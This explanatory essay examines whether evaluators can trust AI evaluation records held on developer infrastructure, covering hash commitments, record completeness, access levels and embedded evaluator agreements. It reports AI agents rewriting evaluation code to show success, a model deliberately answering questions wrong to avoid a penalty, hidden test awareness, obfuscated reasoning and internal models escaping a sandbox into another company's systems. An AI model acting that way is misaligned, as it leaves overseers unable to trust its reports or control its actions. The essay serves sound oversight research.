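# Trusting evaluation evidence generated on infrastructure controlled by the AI developer

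## How an evaluation record is made and where it can go wrong

An AI evaluation is a structured test in which someone gives a model tasks, records what it does and draws a conclusion about what it can do or tends to do. Developers use the results to decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards, and governments and outside researchers use them to judge those decisions. An external evaluator (a person or body outside the developer that assesses the model or the developer's claims about it) seldom has a copy of the model. The model runs on computers that the developer controls, so the record of the test usually originates there too.

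The evaluator therefore has to take a good deal on trust. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed the AI company Anthropic's own assessment of whether two of its models might commit sabotage. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR explains that it had to send the company a checklist of assumptions to confirm. One was that METR could see the model's written reasoning without any summarising or alteration. METR also received estimates of how much the computing behind the models had grown, which it could not directly verify.

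### From the weights to the report

A large language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts. Developers save copies of the weights during training, and each copy is called a checkpoint, or snapshot. One product name can cover several snapshots. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview gives results for the final snapshot with safeguards on, unless it notes otherwise, but some passages concern earlier snapshots or a version without any safeguards.

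An inference server loads the weights and runs the model. The model reads and writes text in tokens, chunks that average roughly four characters in English. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the server picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how often the server picks a less likely token, so the same prompt can produce different outputs. The system prompt, standing instructions placed ahead of the user's text, also affects the output. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the AAIMES Network, an international group of government testing bodies, therefore asks evaluators to report the model version, the temperature and the prompts.

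A model only emits tokens, so it relies on the harness to open files or search the web. When the model produces a tool call, which is text in an agreed format, the harness runs the command and returns the result as new input. This loop repeats until the model submits an answer or hits a limit. A model working in such a loop is called an agent, and the record of one run, with its prompts, outputs, reasoning, tool calls and results, is called a transcript. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, point out that even the starting instructions can be hard to reconstruct, because the benchmark, the agent software and the model provider each supply a part.

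The harness saves the transcript to a log store, and the inference server may keep a separate log of the requests it served. A grader then reads the agent's submission or the whole transcript and returns a score or a label. The grader may be a few lines of code, a person or another language model. Finally, someone summarizes thousands of these results in a report.

The table shows who can write to the record at each step when the whole chain runs on the developer's machines.

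| Step | Developer | Evaluator | Model under test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | No | No, short of a security breach |
| Inference server | Yes | Prompts and some settings | The output tokens |
| Harness | Yes, as operator of the machine | If it supplied the harness | Tool calls; harness files too, if its tools reach them |
| Log store | Yes | Usually read-only at best | If its permissions reach the store |
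| Grader | Yes | If it supplied the grader | The text under judgement; grading code, if its tools reach it |
| Report | Its own; may hold redaction rights over the evaluator's | Its own | If someone asks it to summarise or draft |

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades evidence by the strongest adversary it survives. An agent's own account of its work is grade 0. Logs that the provider controls are grade 1, since the agent cannot rewrite them but the provider can. Grade 2 evidence also survives tampering by the provider after an outsider has witnessed the record, and grade 3 evidence survives a provider that invents the record before it is witnessed. A transcript from the developer's log store is grade 1, and more access does not raise its grade, because an evaluator who can inspect everything, including the weights, may still be looking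 at material that someone could have fabricated.

### What a hash can fix in place

Many methods for protecting records use a cryptographic hash, a function that turns a file of any length into a short string. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always produces the same hash, but changing one comma produces an entirely different one. Nobody has published a practical way to construct two files with the same SHA-256 hash.

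Hashes can also link the entries of a log. For the fifth entry, r₅, the log keeper computes h₅ = H(h₄ ‖ r₅), where H is the hash function, h₄ is the hash computed at the fourth entry, and ‖ means "joined to". Altering the fifth entry later changes h₅ and every hash after it.

A hash chain doesn't protect a record while one party holds both the entries and the hashes, because that party can alter an entry and recompute the rest of the chain almost at once. The chain begins to protect the record when someone else receives the latest hash. Handing over or publishing a hash in this way is a simple form of commitment. Even then, the hash doesn't show whether the record was true to begin with.

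### The worked case

Suppose a developer gives an external evaluator the transcripts of 2,000 agent runs, each with 50,000 output tokens, and claims that none shows a given misbehaviour. The developer ran the agents on its own servers and in its own harness, and the files come from its own log store.

That is 100 million tokens, or about 75 million English words. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 5,000 hours, or about two and a half working years, to read them, not counting what the tools returned. The case is not large by current standards. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a test of hacking ability in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, raised the token budget from 10 million to 100 million. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the 100-million-token budget.

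If the records can be fully trusted, 2,000 independent runs without misbehaviour put an upper bound on how often the model misbehaves. Let p be the chance of misbehaviour in one run. The chance of seeing none in 2,000 runs is (1 − p)²⁰⁰⁰, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 0.15%. The evaluator could therefore say with 95% confidence that, under these test conditions, the model misbehaves in fewer than about one run in 670.

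Suppose the developer made 2,020 runs and withheld the 20 that went wrong. The failure rate across all runs is then about 1 in 100, more than six times the bound, even though every transcript the evaluator received is genuine.

### Four properties of a trustworthy record

"Authentic" is too loose a word for what the evaluator needs. A record can be sound in three respects and fail in a fourth.

*Model identity* means that the outputs came from the claimed weights under the claimed settings. Suppose a configuration file on the inference server still points to last month's checkpoint. All 2,000 runs arrive unaltered, and each transcript correctly records the prompts, commands and results, but the evaluator has tested the wrong model. Small attribution errors do happen. The day after publishing the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic removed a quotation that it had wrongly credited to that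 model. The quotation came from an older model, Claude Opus 4.6.

*Integrity* means that nobody has altered the record since it was made. A record can lose integrity and still be true. For example, an employee might replace colleagues' names with initials in the stored transcripts and tell no one. The transcripts still come from the right model, include every run, and describe events correctly. But the files no longer match their original hashes, and the evaluator cannot tell from the mismatch alone whether someone changed names or cut out an incriminating command. It is worse when a record has integrity but is false, as when the developer makes up a transcript and nobody alters it afterwards.

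*Completeness* means that no relevant run is missing. Withholding the twenty runs violates completeness but leaves the other three properties intact for the 2,000 that remain. Linked hashes don't reveal the omission if the runs never entered the log. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legally usable records of what AI systems do, notes that an unlogged action leaves no gap in the chain. It proposes requiring every external action to pass through a software gate that records the action before executing it. Someone also has to decide, before the results are in, whether crashed runs and debugging runs count as relevant.

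Material can also go missing inside a single file. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a company that checked its own register of 3,413 public web addresses and excluded 82 because its instrument might have read only part of the page. For 74 of them, the reading was exactly 8,388,608 bytes long, the instrument's maximum. A hash of such a file is correct, but it is evidence about only the first part of the page. A transcript that stops at token 45,000 of 50,000 has the same defect.

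*Faithfulness* means the record matches what happened, including why the model acted as it did. Suppose a bug in the harness returns "command succeeded" for commands that timed out. The right model ran and the transcripts are complete and unaltered, but they describe file changes that never took place. A gap between the model's stated and actual reasons is harder to find, because there may be no second source to compare with. METR doubted Anthropic's argument that a model with bad motives would have had to reveal them in its written reasoning. METR thought a model could learn in training to omit them, especially if the training had put pressure on the reasoning text itself.

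### Whether the test predicts use

If all four properties hold, the evaluator knows what the claimed model did in 2,000 tests but still has to determine whether it would behave the same way in deployment. This is a question of external validity, and signatures and hashes provide no evidence about it.

The particular worry with recent models is evaluation awareness, meaning that a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently because of it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave twelve models a mixture of transcripts from tests and real use and asked them which was which. It scored the answers by AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher "this is a test" rating than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect sorting 1. The twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in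 each company's family did best.

A model can recognise that it is being tested without mentioning it, and *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) measures recognition and mention separately. The two can move in opposite directions. AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6, when asked afterwards, identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5, while its unprompted remarks about being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, according to figures collected in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026). An evaluator who searched the transcripts for such remarks would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of being tested. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic examined the model's internal activity as well as its words. It found signs that the model suspected a test without writing so in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural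 tests, the news site Transformer reported in *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*.

How much this changes behaviour is less settled. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites one experiment in which artificially raising or lowering awareness changed safety-relevant behaviour, though the size and direction of the change varied between models. In another experiment it cites, adding or deleting written remarks about being tested barely affected the answers. OpenAI reports that when the testing group Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 a reason to underperform, the model showed clear signs of awareness in 52% of samples and still answered correctly. AISI sensibly argues that suspicion matters less when the task itself provokes it, provided that real users set the same kinds of task, because the model would then be just as suspicious in use. *The Evaluation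 Differential* (2026) cautiously proposes audits that end in a restricted claim instead of a score. In the worked case, the claim would be about runs in conditions like these 2,000.

### Four causes of bad evidence

Honest error is the best documented way for an evaluation record to go wrong. Kirgis and colleagues examined a widely used test of airline customer-service agents and found faults in 25 of its 50 tasks, such as contradictory policies and wrong database entries. When they dropped those tasks, the average share of tasks that agents could complete in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Developers also make errors in statements about their own training. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning, but looked again when METR asked for details and found that the pressure may not have been negligible. In its *Alignment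 Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview, Anthropic acknowledges errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. One error exposed about 8% of the model's reasoning traces to the reward function, the part of training that scores outputs. Redwood Research notes in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that this error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected two earlier models. Such training can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good, which makes the reasoning in every later transcript less faithful.

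A developer can report selectively without saying anything false. It might run a batch, dislike the result, adjust a prompt and hand over only the second batch, and the staff involved may sincerely think the first one did not count. Open redaction is less serious because readers at least know that something is missing. When METR prepared its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, but METR had the right to disclose this.

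Deliberate falsification means that people at the developer alter or invent records. In its 2025 review, METR tried a modest check against misrepresentation by asking to interview employees who had not seen the company's checklist answers. By the time of writing, it had managed one interview, which turned up no substantial inconsistency. Such interviews would not stop a determined forger, but they do raise the number of people who would have to lie.

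The model itself can also interfere with an evaluation, without anyone at the developer knowing. Kirgis and colleagues collect cases of agents that changed evaluation code so that it reported success regardless of what they had done. They also cite a run in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should get physics questions wrong on purpose because too high a score would bring a penalty. Anthropic reports rare cases of active obfuscation by earlier versions of Mythos Preview. In such cases the developer may be as badly misled as the evaluator, so both have good reason to cooperate.

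A check built for one of these causes can be useless against another. A hash can reveal that a score was changed after it was hashed, but not that it was wrong to begin with. Statistical tests for invented data look for the patterns people leave when they make up numbers, so they can't detect that a developer reported 2,000 genuine runs and withheld others. Rerunning the claimed model on the recorded inputs can expose a swapped checkpoint or an invented output, but if the model gave a false reason the first time, an exact rerun will repeat it. Interviews can reveal only what employees know. Close reading of transcripts finds broken graders and strange behaviour, but it is a poor defence against forgery because a developer could have a language model write 2,000 plausible transcripts that show nothing wrong.

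## What developers let outside evaluators see

The developer usually chooses what an external evaluator may examine, which determines what the evaluator can check. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) reports that third-party evaluators have typically tested model checkpoints through an API, an interface that accepts prompts and returns the model's outputs.

An evaluator using an API has more control over the record than the evaluator in the worked case. It writes the prompts, can run its own harness and saves each output as it arrives, so it knows how many runs there were and nobody can hold back the bad ones. In the worked case the developer did all three, and the evaluator has only 2,000 files. An evaluator using an API still can't see which weights produced the answers.

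### Three levels of access

People use "access" for several different things. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates access to the model from information about it and from the time an evaluator has to use either. It also distinguishes three depths of access to the model. With black-box access, an evaluator can send prompts and read the outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as the probabilities it assigned to possible next tokens, and lets the evaluator fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen data). With white-box access, the evaluator can read and change the model's internal activity.

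From these they build three access levels, AL1 to AL3. Each level includes everything in the level before it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about the developer's own evaluations | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and outputs, raw reasoning, earlier checkpoints, a version without harmlessness training, safety filters on or off | Assertions about the runs, including any conflicting results | At least 20 business days |
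| AL2 | Token probabilities, control over sampling, fine-tuning, the safety filters' responses | Detailed description of the methods | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Internal activity, training signals, fine-tuning towards any goal the evaluator sets | Full reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues match AL1 to what the code calls best practice, AL2 to the state of the art and AL3 to more innovative methods, though they concede that other readings are possible. In practice, evaluators often had less access. External evaluators had one week each with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and as of January 2026 no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access to a closed model. AL1 to AL3 describe what an evaluator receives, while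 the AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describe how much assurance an audit provides.

The worked case doesn't fit any of the levels. The evaluator sees transcripts of the developer's own evaluations, which belong to AL3, but can't send the model prompts, which even AL1 would allow. Information doesn't make up for limited access to the model. An evaluator who has the full training data but can only prompt the model can still miss a backdoor, meaning a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers.

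At AL1, evaluators have to take the developer's word for much of the information they receive. For example, OpenAI once attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. METR couldn't check the statement, but OpenAI would have been accountable if it later proved false.

### The pilot with four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is broader than a pre-release test of one model. It assesses whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. Each also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how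 fast progress was going. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust.

METR could test the models' capabilities itself, but its knowledge of internal monitoring depended much more on what the companies told it.

The terms gave METR more editorial freedom than before. Some earlier agreements had required it to submit evaluation reports for approval. This time METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public facts could appear in the public report. METR then wrote the public report without needing anyone's approval. The companies saw a draft one week before publication. METR made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments.

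Two other terms weakened the public report as evidence. Any company could leave the pilot silently, for any reason, until it had approved non-public information for publication. Readers therefore can't know whether another company started and then left, which is the same problem as the twenty withheld runs but on a larger scale. METR also noted redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so the report omits some supporting details without telling readers.

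METR reported that its need for good working relationships with the companies affected both the design of the pilot and individual decisions. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It sometimes dropped unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main assessment. An editor might cut such claims for good reasons, but only METR knows which ones it cut.

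### Evaluators move inside

An embedded evaluator works inside the developer, with access close to an employee's. Charnock and colleagues date the first embedded assessment of a frontier AI company's internal systems to March 2026. One METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, and found several vulnerabilities Anthropic had not known about. This is unusually good evidence because the evaluator made the attacks and did not need to trust Anthropic's logs to know that the monitors had missed them.

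In the second engagement, the evaluators arrived after the event. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI in July and August 2026 investigating an incident in which internal models had escaped their sandbox, a closed-off test environment, and broken into the production systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material to analyze that they had to delegate a substantial part of the work to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

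In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, unilaterally committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators on an ongoing basis. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised independent evaluators employee-like access, and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft signalled general support. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that companies pledged in the accord to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could keep that pledge without giving anyone employee-like access.

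"Employee-like" access is a loose standard, since a new sales recruit and a senior safety researcher are both employees. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 people, calls for the same access as senior staff who carry out comparable risk assessments, including candid one-to-one conversations with colleagues. Charnock et al. recommend much the same, and add that developers should give reasons for refusing a request.

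The Forum's other four conditions concern the evaluator's position:

- The evaluator keeps full editorial control. No AI company owns or governs it, gives it other significant business or makes its pay depend on its findings.
- Each developer hosts several evaluation organisations with different expertise and lets them disclose their disagreements.
- Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company has a limited time to request redactions, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' data, privacy, security or public safety.
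- The company can't retaliate over an unflattering result, whether by suing the evaluator or by leaving it without funds.

Some signatories lead or work for organisations that hoped to be embedded, including METR and the non-profit research lab Transluce. They signed in a personal capacity, but the letter also reads as an opening position in a negotiation.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. It wants its evaluators to have expertise in testing frontier models and to hold no equity in the company they assess. Anthropic said the public can't simply see the evidence because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing and training,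 is commercially sensitive. Instead, the evaluators see the evidence and give the public reasoned conclusions.

### Two chains of trust

Under that arrangement, the evaluator has to trust the records it gets from the developer, and the public has to trust the evaluator's account of them. A reader who is 90% confident that the records are sound and 90% confident that the evaluator has judged and reported them soundly should be only 81% confident in both, assuming the two are independent. Deeper access can strengthen the evaluator's trust in the records without giving the public anything more to check.

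For its November assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working there from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. But Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

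Inside access let METR compare what Anthropic published with what it wrote privately. Anthropic's public report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic was less certain in a private version that METR read. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered an overall speed-up above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

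METR found that gap, which nobody else outside Anthropic could have found, by comparing two Anthropic documents. But if the figures behind both documents had been wrong, the comparison would not have revealed the error.

The public had much less evidence. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

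Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure about it. Readers would lose little by relying on a summary if the evidence clearly pointed one way, but here they can't check whether METR's interpretation was the best one.

The parts METR could publish show what such a disagreement might look like. Using Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index, METR estimated that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. When it included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. A sceptical reader can assess these explanations but not the redacted evidence.

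METR disagreed with Anthropic even though Anthropic had redaction rights. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

In the four-company pilot, METR reported that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. At Anthropic, where it had deeper access, most of the best evidence stayed private. Two cases don't establish a rule, but deeper access will probably mean more private evidence, because the closer evaluators get to a company's training methods and computing, the more they see that is worth hiding from competitors.

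### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's September promise. OpenAI presented them as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, which Mowshowitz finds plausible, but did not mention Altman's stronger promise. OpenAI says evaluators get access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". Transluce says more bluntly, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

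Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, is sending the largest team whose size has been stated. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens in internal use, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. For the first stage, OpenAI will provide selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, evaluation results and monitoring systems.

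Apollo's terms, as Mowshowitz quotes them, bar it from publishing information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule keeps rumour out of public reports, but it also gives OpenAI some control over evidence from private conversations with its staff, one of the few sources that a dishonest company would find hard to manage.

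Transluce's position is closest to the worked case. For six weeks from early December, it will review some of OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations, which test whether models deceive, manipulate or cheat. It will receive many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. Unlike the evaluator in the worked case, it can also run some of its own tests on the available models, including at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Readers would therefore learn that OpenAI had withheld a batch of transcripts only if Transluce had known to ask for it.

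METR intends to study misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from scores. METR sets its own priorities within that run and the agreed limits on access. It can sample checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records, and look for failures that OpenAI's own tests missed. The two organisations have also agreed in principle on another test of OpenAI's monitoring system. METR reported in October that it and Redwood had spent three weeks attacking that system and found new vulnerabilities.

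Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), has a different task. Its researchers will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models to monitor and debug training. Goodfire will publish what it learns as it works, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work, which seems right. The work may well make the models safer but do little to help outsiders judge OpenAI's claims.

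The table compares the four engagements whose terms are clearest.

| Evaluator and host | Scope | Duration | Publication | Right to disclose limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at four companies | Risk of rogue deployments | One month, Feb–Mar 2026 | Own report; each company controls its non-public facts | METR notes only redactions it judges highly relevant; companies may exit silently |
| METR at Anthropic | Whether AI is speeding up AI research | 11 weeks, Aug–Oct 2026 | Own report; Anthropic may redact non-public information | Yes, including whether findings depend on redacted material |
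| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models subvert oversight | Four months | Two reports; OpenAI may request redaction of confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Yes, including refused attestations |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of internal alignment tests | Six weeks from Dec 2026 | Results on released models only; OpenAI may request redaction of non-public information | Yes, including refused access |

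Evaluators' right to disclose limits on their access has grown since the spring. Apollo Research calls this "meta-transparency" and considers it essential. Such disclosure lets readers tell whether evaluators looked and found nothing or were not allowed to look, though it doesn't supply the missing evidence.

The bar on publishing results about internal-only models is harder to defend. The Forum's conditions let a company redact for particular reasons, but this rule blocks all findings about the models the public knows least about, whatever those findings show. Transluce has one safeguard. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive its unredacted findings and can compare them with the public version, although readers then have to trust the committee as well.

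### Whether deep access is enough

The strongest argument for embedding evaluators is that testing a finished model from outside misses too much. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model may do its worst damage inside the company, long before release. How dangerous it is also depends on the monitors and procedures around it, which outsiders can't test through an API. Evaluation awareness strengthens the argument, because if a model suspects it is being tested, its polite answers tell an outsider little about how it behaves when doing real work.

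METR's record supports this. Its staff found flaws in monitoring systems at both Anthropic and OpenAI by attacking them, and noticed the gap between the public and private speed-up figures by reading both. An embedded evaluator can also follow up on surprising results. In the worked case, the evaluator could ask the engineers how many runs they had started, look for traces of the jobs elsewhere in the company's systems, and ask to see any missing runs. A forger would then have to make the records in several systems agree with each other and with several people's accounts.

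*In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), an article from the American think tank Brookings, states the opposing view in its title and asks how to make the results of such access useful. The distinction between access and evidence is sound. On Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale, logs that the developer can edit stay at grade 1 even when the evaluator has a login, though reading more of them makes deception harder. METR has said that the practices in its 2025 review would not have been robust to a developer trying to game the review.

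Embedded evaluators also have limited time. Two and a half people working 40 hours a week for eleven weeks have about 1,100 hours, and Apollo's six people will have roughly 4,100 hours over four months. Reading every transcript in the worked case would take 5,000 hours, so evaluators have to read a sample or use AI to read for them. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's data analysis at Anthropic mostly used free tokens from the company, so the developer supplied part of what METR used to check the developer's own records.

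Advocates of embedding accept much of this. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. Apollo proposes organising the work around specific safety claims that an evaluator can try to verify or falsify. That would help in the worked case, because an evaluator could test the claim "we made 2,000 runs and none showed the misbehaviour" by searching for other runs, whereas "none of these 2,000 runs shows the misbehaviour" is only a claim about the files. Charnock and colleagues would also replace short visits with continuous assessment and detailed public reports at least every quarter, so that evaluators could see whether a developer had fixed what they found.

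The most serious reason to doubt METR's independence is that, by its own admission, it needs the companies' goodwill. A company that dislikes a report can decline to host the next assessment. Critics have also pointed to personal ties between Anthropic's founders and a grant-maker that supported METR's parent organisation, the Alignment Research Center, before METR became a separate body. Those ties give readers a reason to look at how METR behaves when it disagrees with a company, though they don't show that it has softened any finding.

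METR took no payment from Anthropic for the autumn assessment, and in August it reported about $71 million in funding commitments over six months, so it does not depend on fees from the companies it assesses. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. The report relied on a staff survey that METR considered too small and too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR published its original review alongside an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, so readers could see what the company had first submitted.

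Those are real criticisms, and Anthropic gave METR more access after receiving them. But in both the May and November reviews, METR agreed with Anthropic that the overall risk was low. In May, it based this judgment partly on its own tests of the model and partly on the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field. A finding that the risk was high and that Anthropic should hold back a profitable model would be a much harder test of whether METR could publish freely and still be invited back.

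## Is the model tested the model claimed?

An evaluator with generous access and full editorial control can still test the wrong model. Even the right checkpoint can behave quite differently depending on how the developer serves it.

### What counts as the same model

*CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which studies services that sell access to coding agents, offers a workable definition. In it, a claim about a model consists of a set of weights and a list of the configurations in which the provider may serve them. The provider is honest if it serves those weights in one of the listed configurations throughout the audit. The configurations cover numerical precision, the system prompt, and the sampling and reasoning settings. A safety evaluation also has to specify safeguards and routing, since either can determine whether a harmful answer reaches the user.

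| Part of the claim | How it can differ under the same name |
|---|---|
| Weights | An earlier checkpoint, or one that the developer has trained further |
| Numerical precision | 8 or 4 bits for each weight instead of 16, which saves memory and slightly changes the outputs (quantisation) |
| System prompt | Text that the provider adds without telling the user |
| Sampling settings | A different temperature, or no written reasoning |
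| Safeguards | Filters that block or replace some answers |
| Routing | A cheaper model that answers some requests, for instance when servers are busy |

The software that runs a model can change its benchmark scores. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, kept the weights, sampling settings and hardware fixed and ran the same benchmarks on five inference engines. The choice of engine moved scores by up to 16.6 percentage points. An evaluator who sees a model score ten points below the developer's figure therefore can't conclude that the weights are different.

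Whether the claimed model answered the evaluator is also a separate question from whether the developer later deployed that same model. Two well-known cases show the different ways these checks can fail.

### Reflection 70B

In September 2024 Matt Shumer, of the start-up OthersideAI, announced Reflection 70B, a model that wrote an answer, reflected on it and corrected its mistakes. Glaive AI supplied synthetic training data. Shumer published the weights, but the model did not perform as well as claimed at launch, as The Decoder reported in *World's best open source model falls short of promised performance*.

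Shumer also hosted a private API for the model, and some people came to believe that it was passing their requests to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In *Report*, a thread opened by gileneo on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, one user cited how the API split text into tokens, the system message that people had extracted from it, and answers that pointed to Claude. Another user objected that this evidence came from a broken connection through a third-party service, that nobody could reproduce it, and that anyone could run the published weights.

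IBM reported that Shumer apologised five days after the announcement, writing "I got ahead of myself". Glaive's Sahil Chaudhary later published a post-mortem. According to VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post mortem report*, he traced inflated scores on two mathematics benchmarks to a bug in how the evaluation code handled responses from an external API.

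The bug was an honest error that affected the scores, not which model was tested. A hidden connection to Claude would have meant that users were not testing the model claimed, and it would have been hard to explain as an accident. But the users' evidence could only show what the API's answers resembled, not who had set up the connection or why. Outsiders could check the benchmark claims because they had the weights, and later the evaluation code, but they couldn't inspect the private server.

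### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025. The launch text, quoted in Willison's *Llama 4*, reported that an "experimental chat version" scored 1417 on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The version Meta released to the public was different.

Meta had not hidden this completely. The entry's name ended in "Experimental", and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customised models. But readers had no indication that the score did not belong to the freely available model. On 8 April, LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to please human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena tightened its policies and released more than 2,000 of the comparisons. These showed that the experimental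 version consistently wrote longer and more heavily formatted answers, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

LMArena then tested the public version. By 11 April it ranked below three older models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, according to AIChief's *Meta's Maverick AI model ranks lower in chat benchmark* (2025). AiNews reported that Meta said it had "optimized for conversationality" in the experimental version.

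LMArena tested exactly the model that Meta sent, so a check on the first question would have found nothing wrong; the failure was on the second. Meta clearly chose a customised version deliberately. It is harder to say whether Meta meant readers to credit the public model with the score, and LMArena described the dispute as a difference over its policy. Either way, the result was misleading for someone choosing a model from the leaderboard. If Meta also tried other variants privately, that would be a problem of completeness instead.

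### Comparing samples of answers

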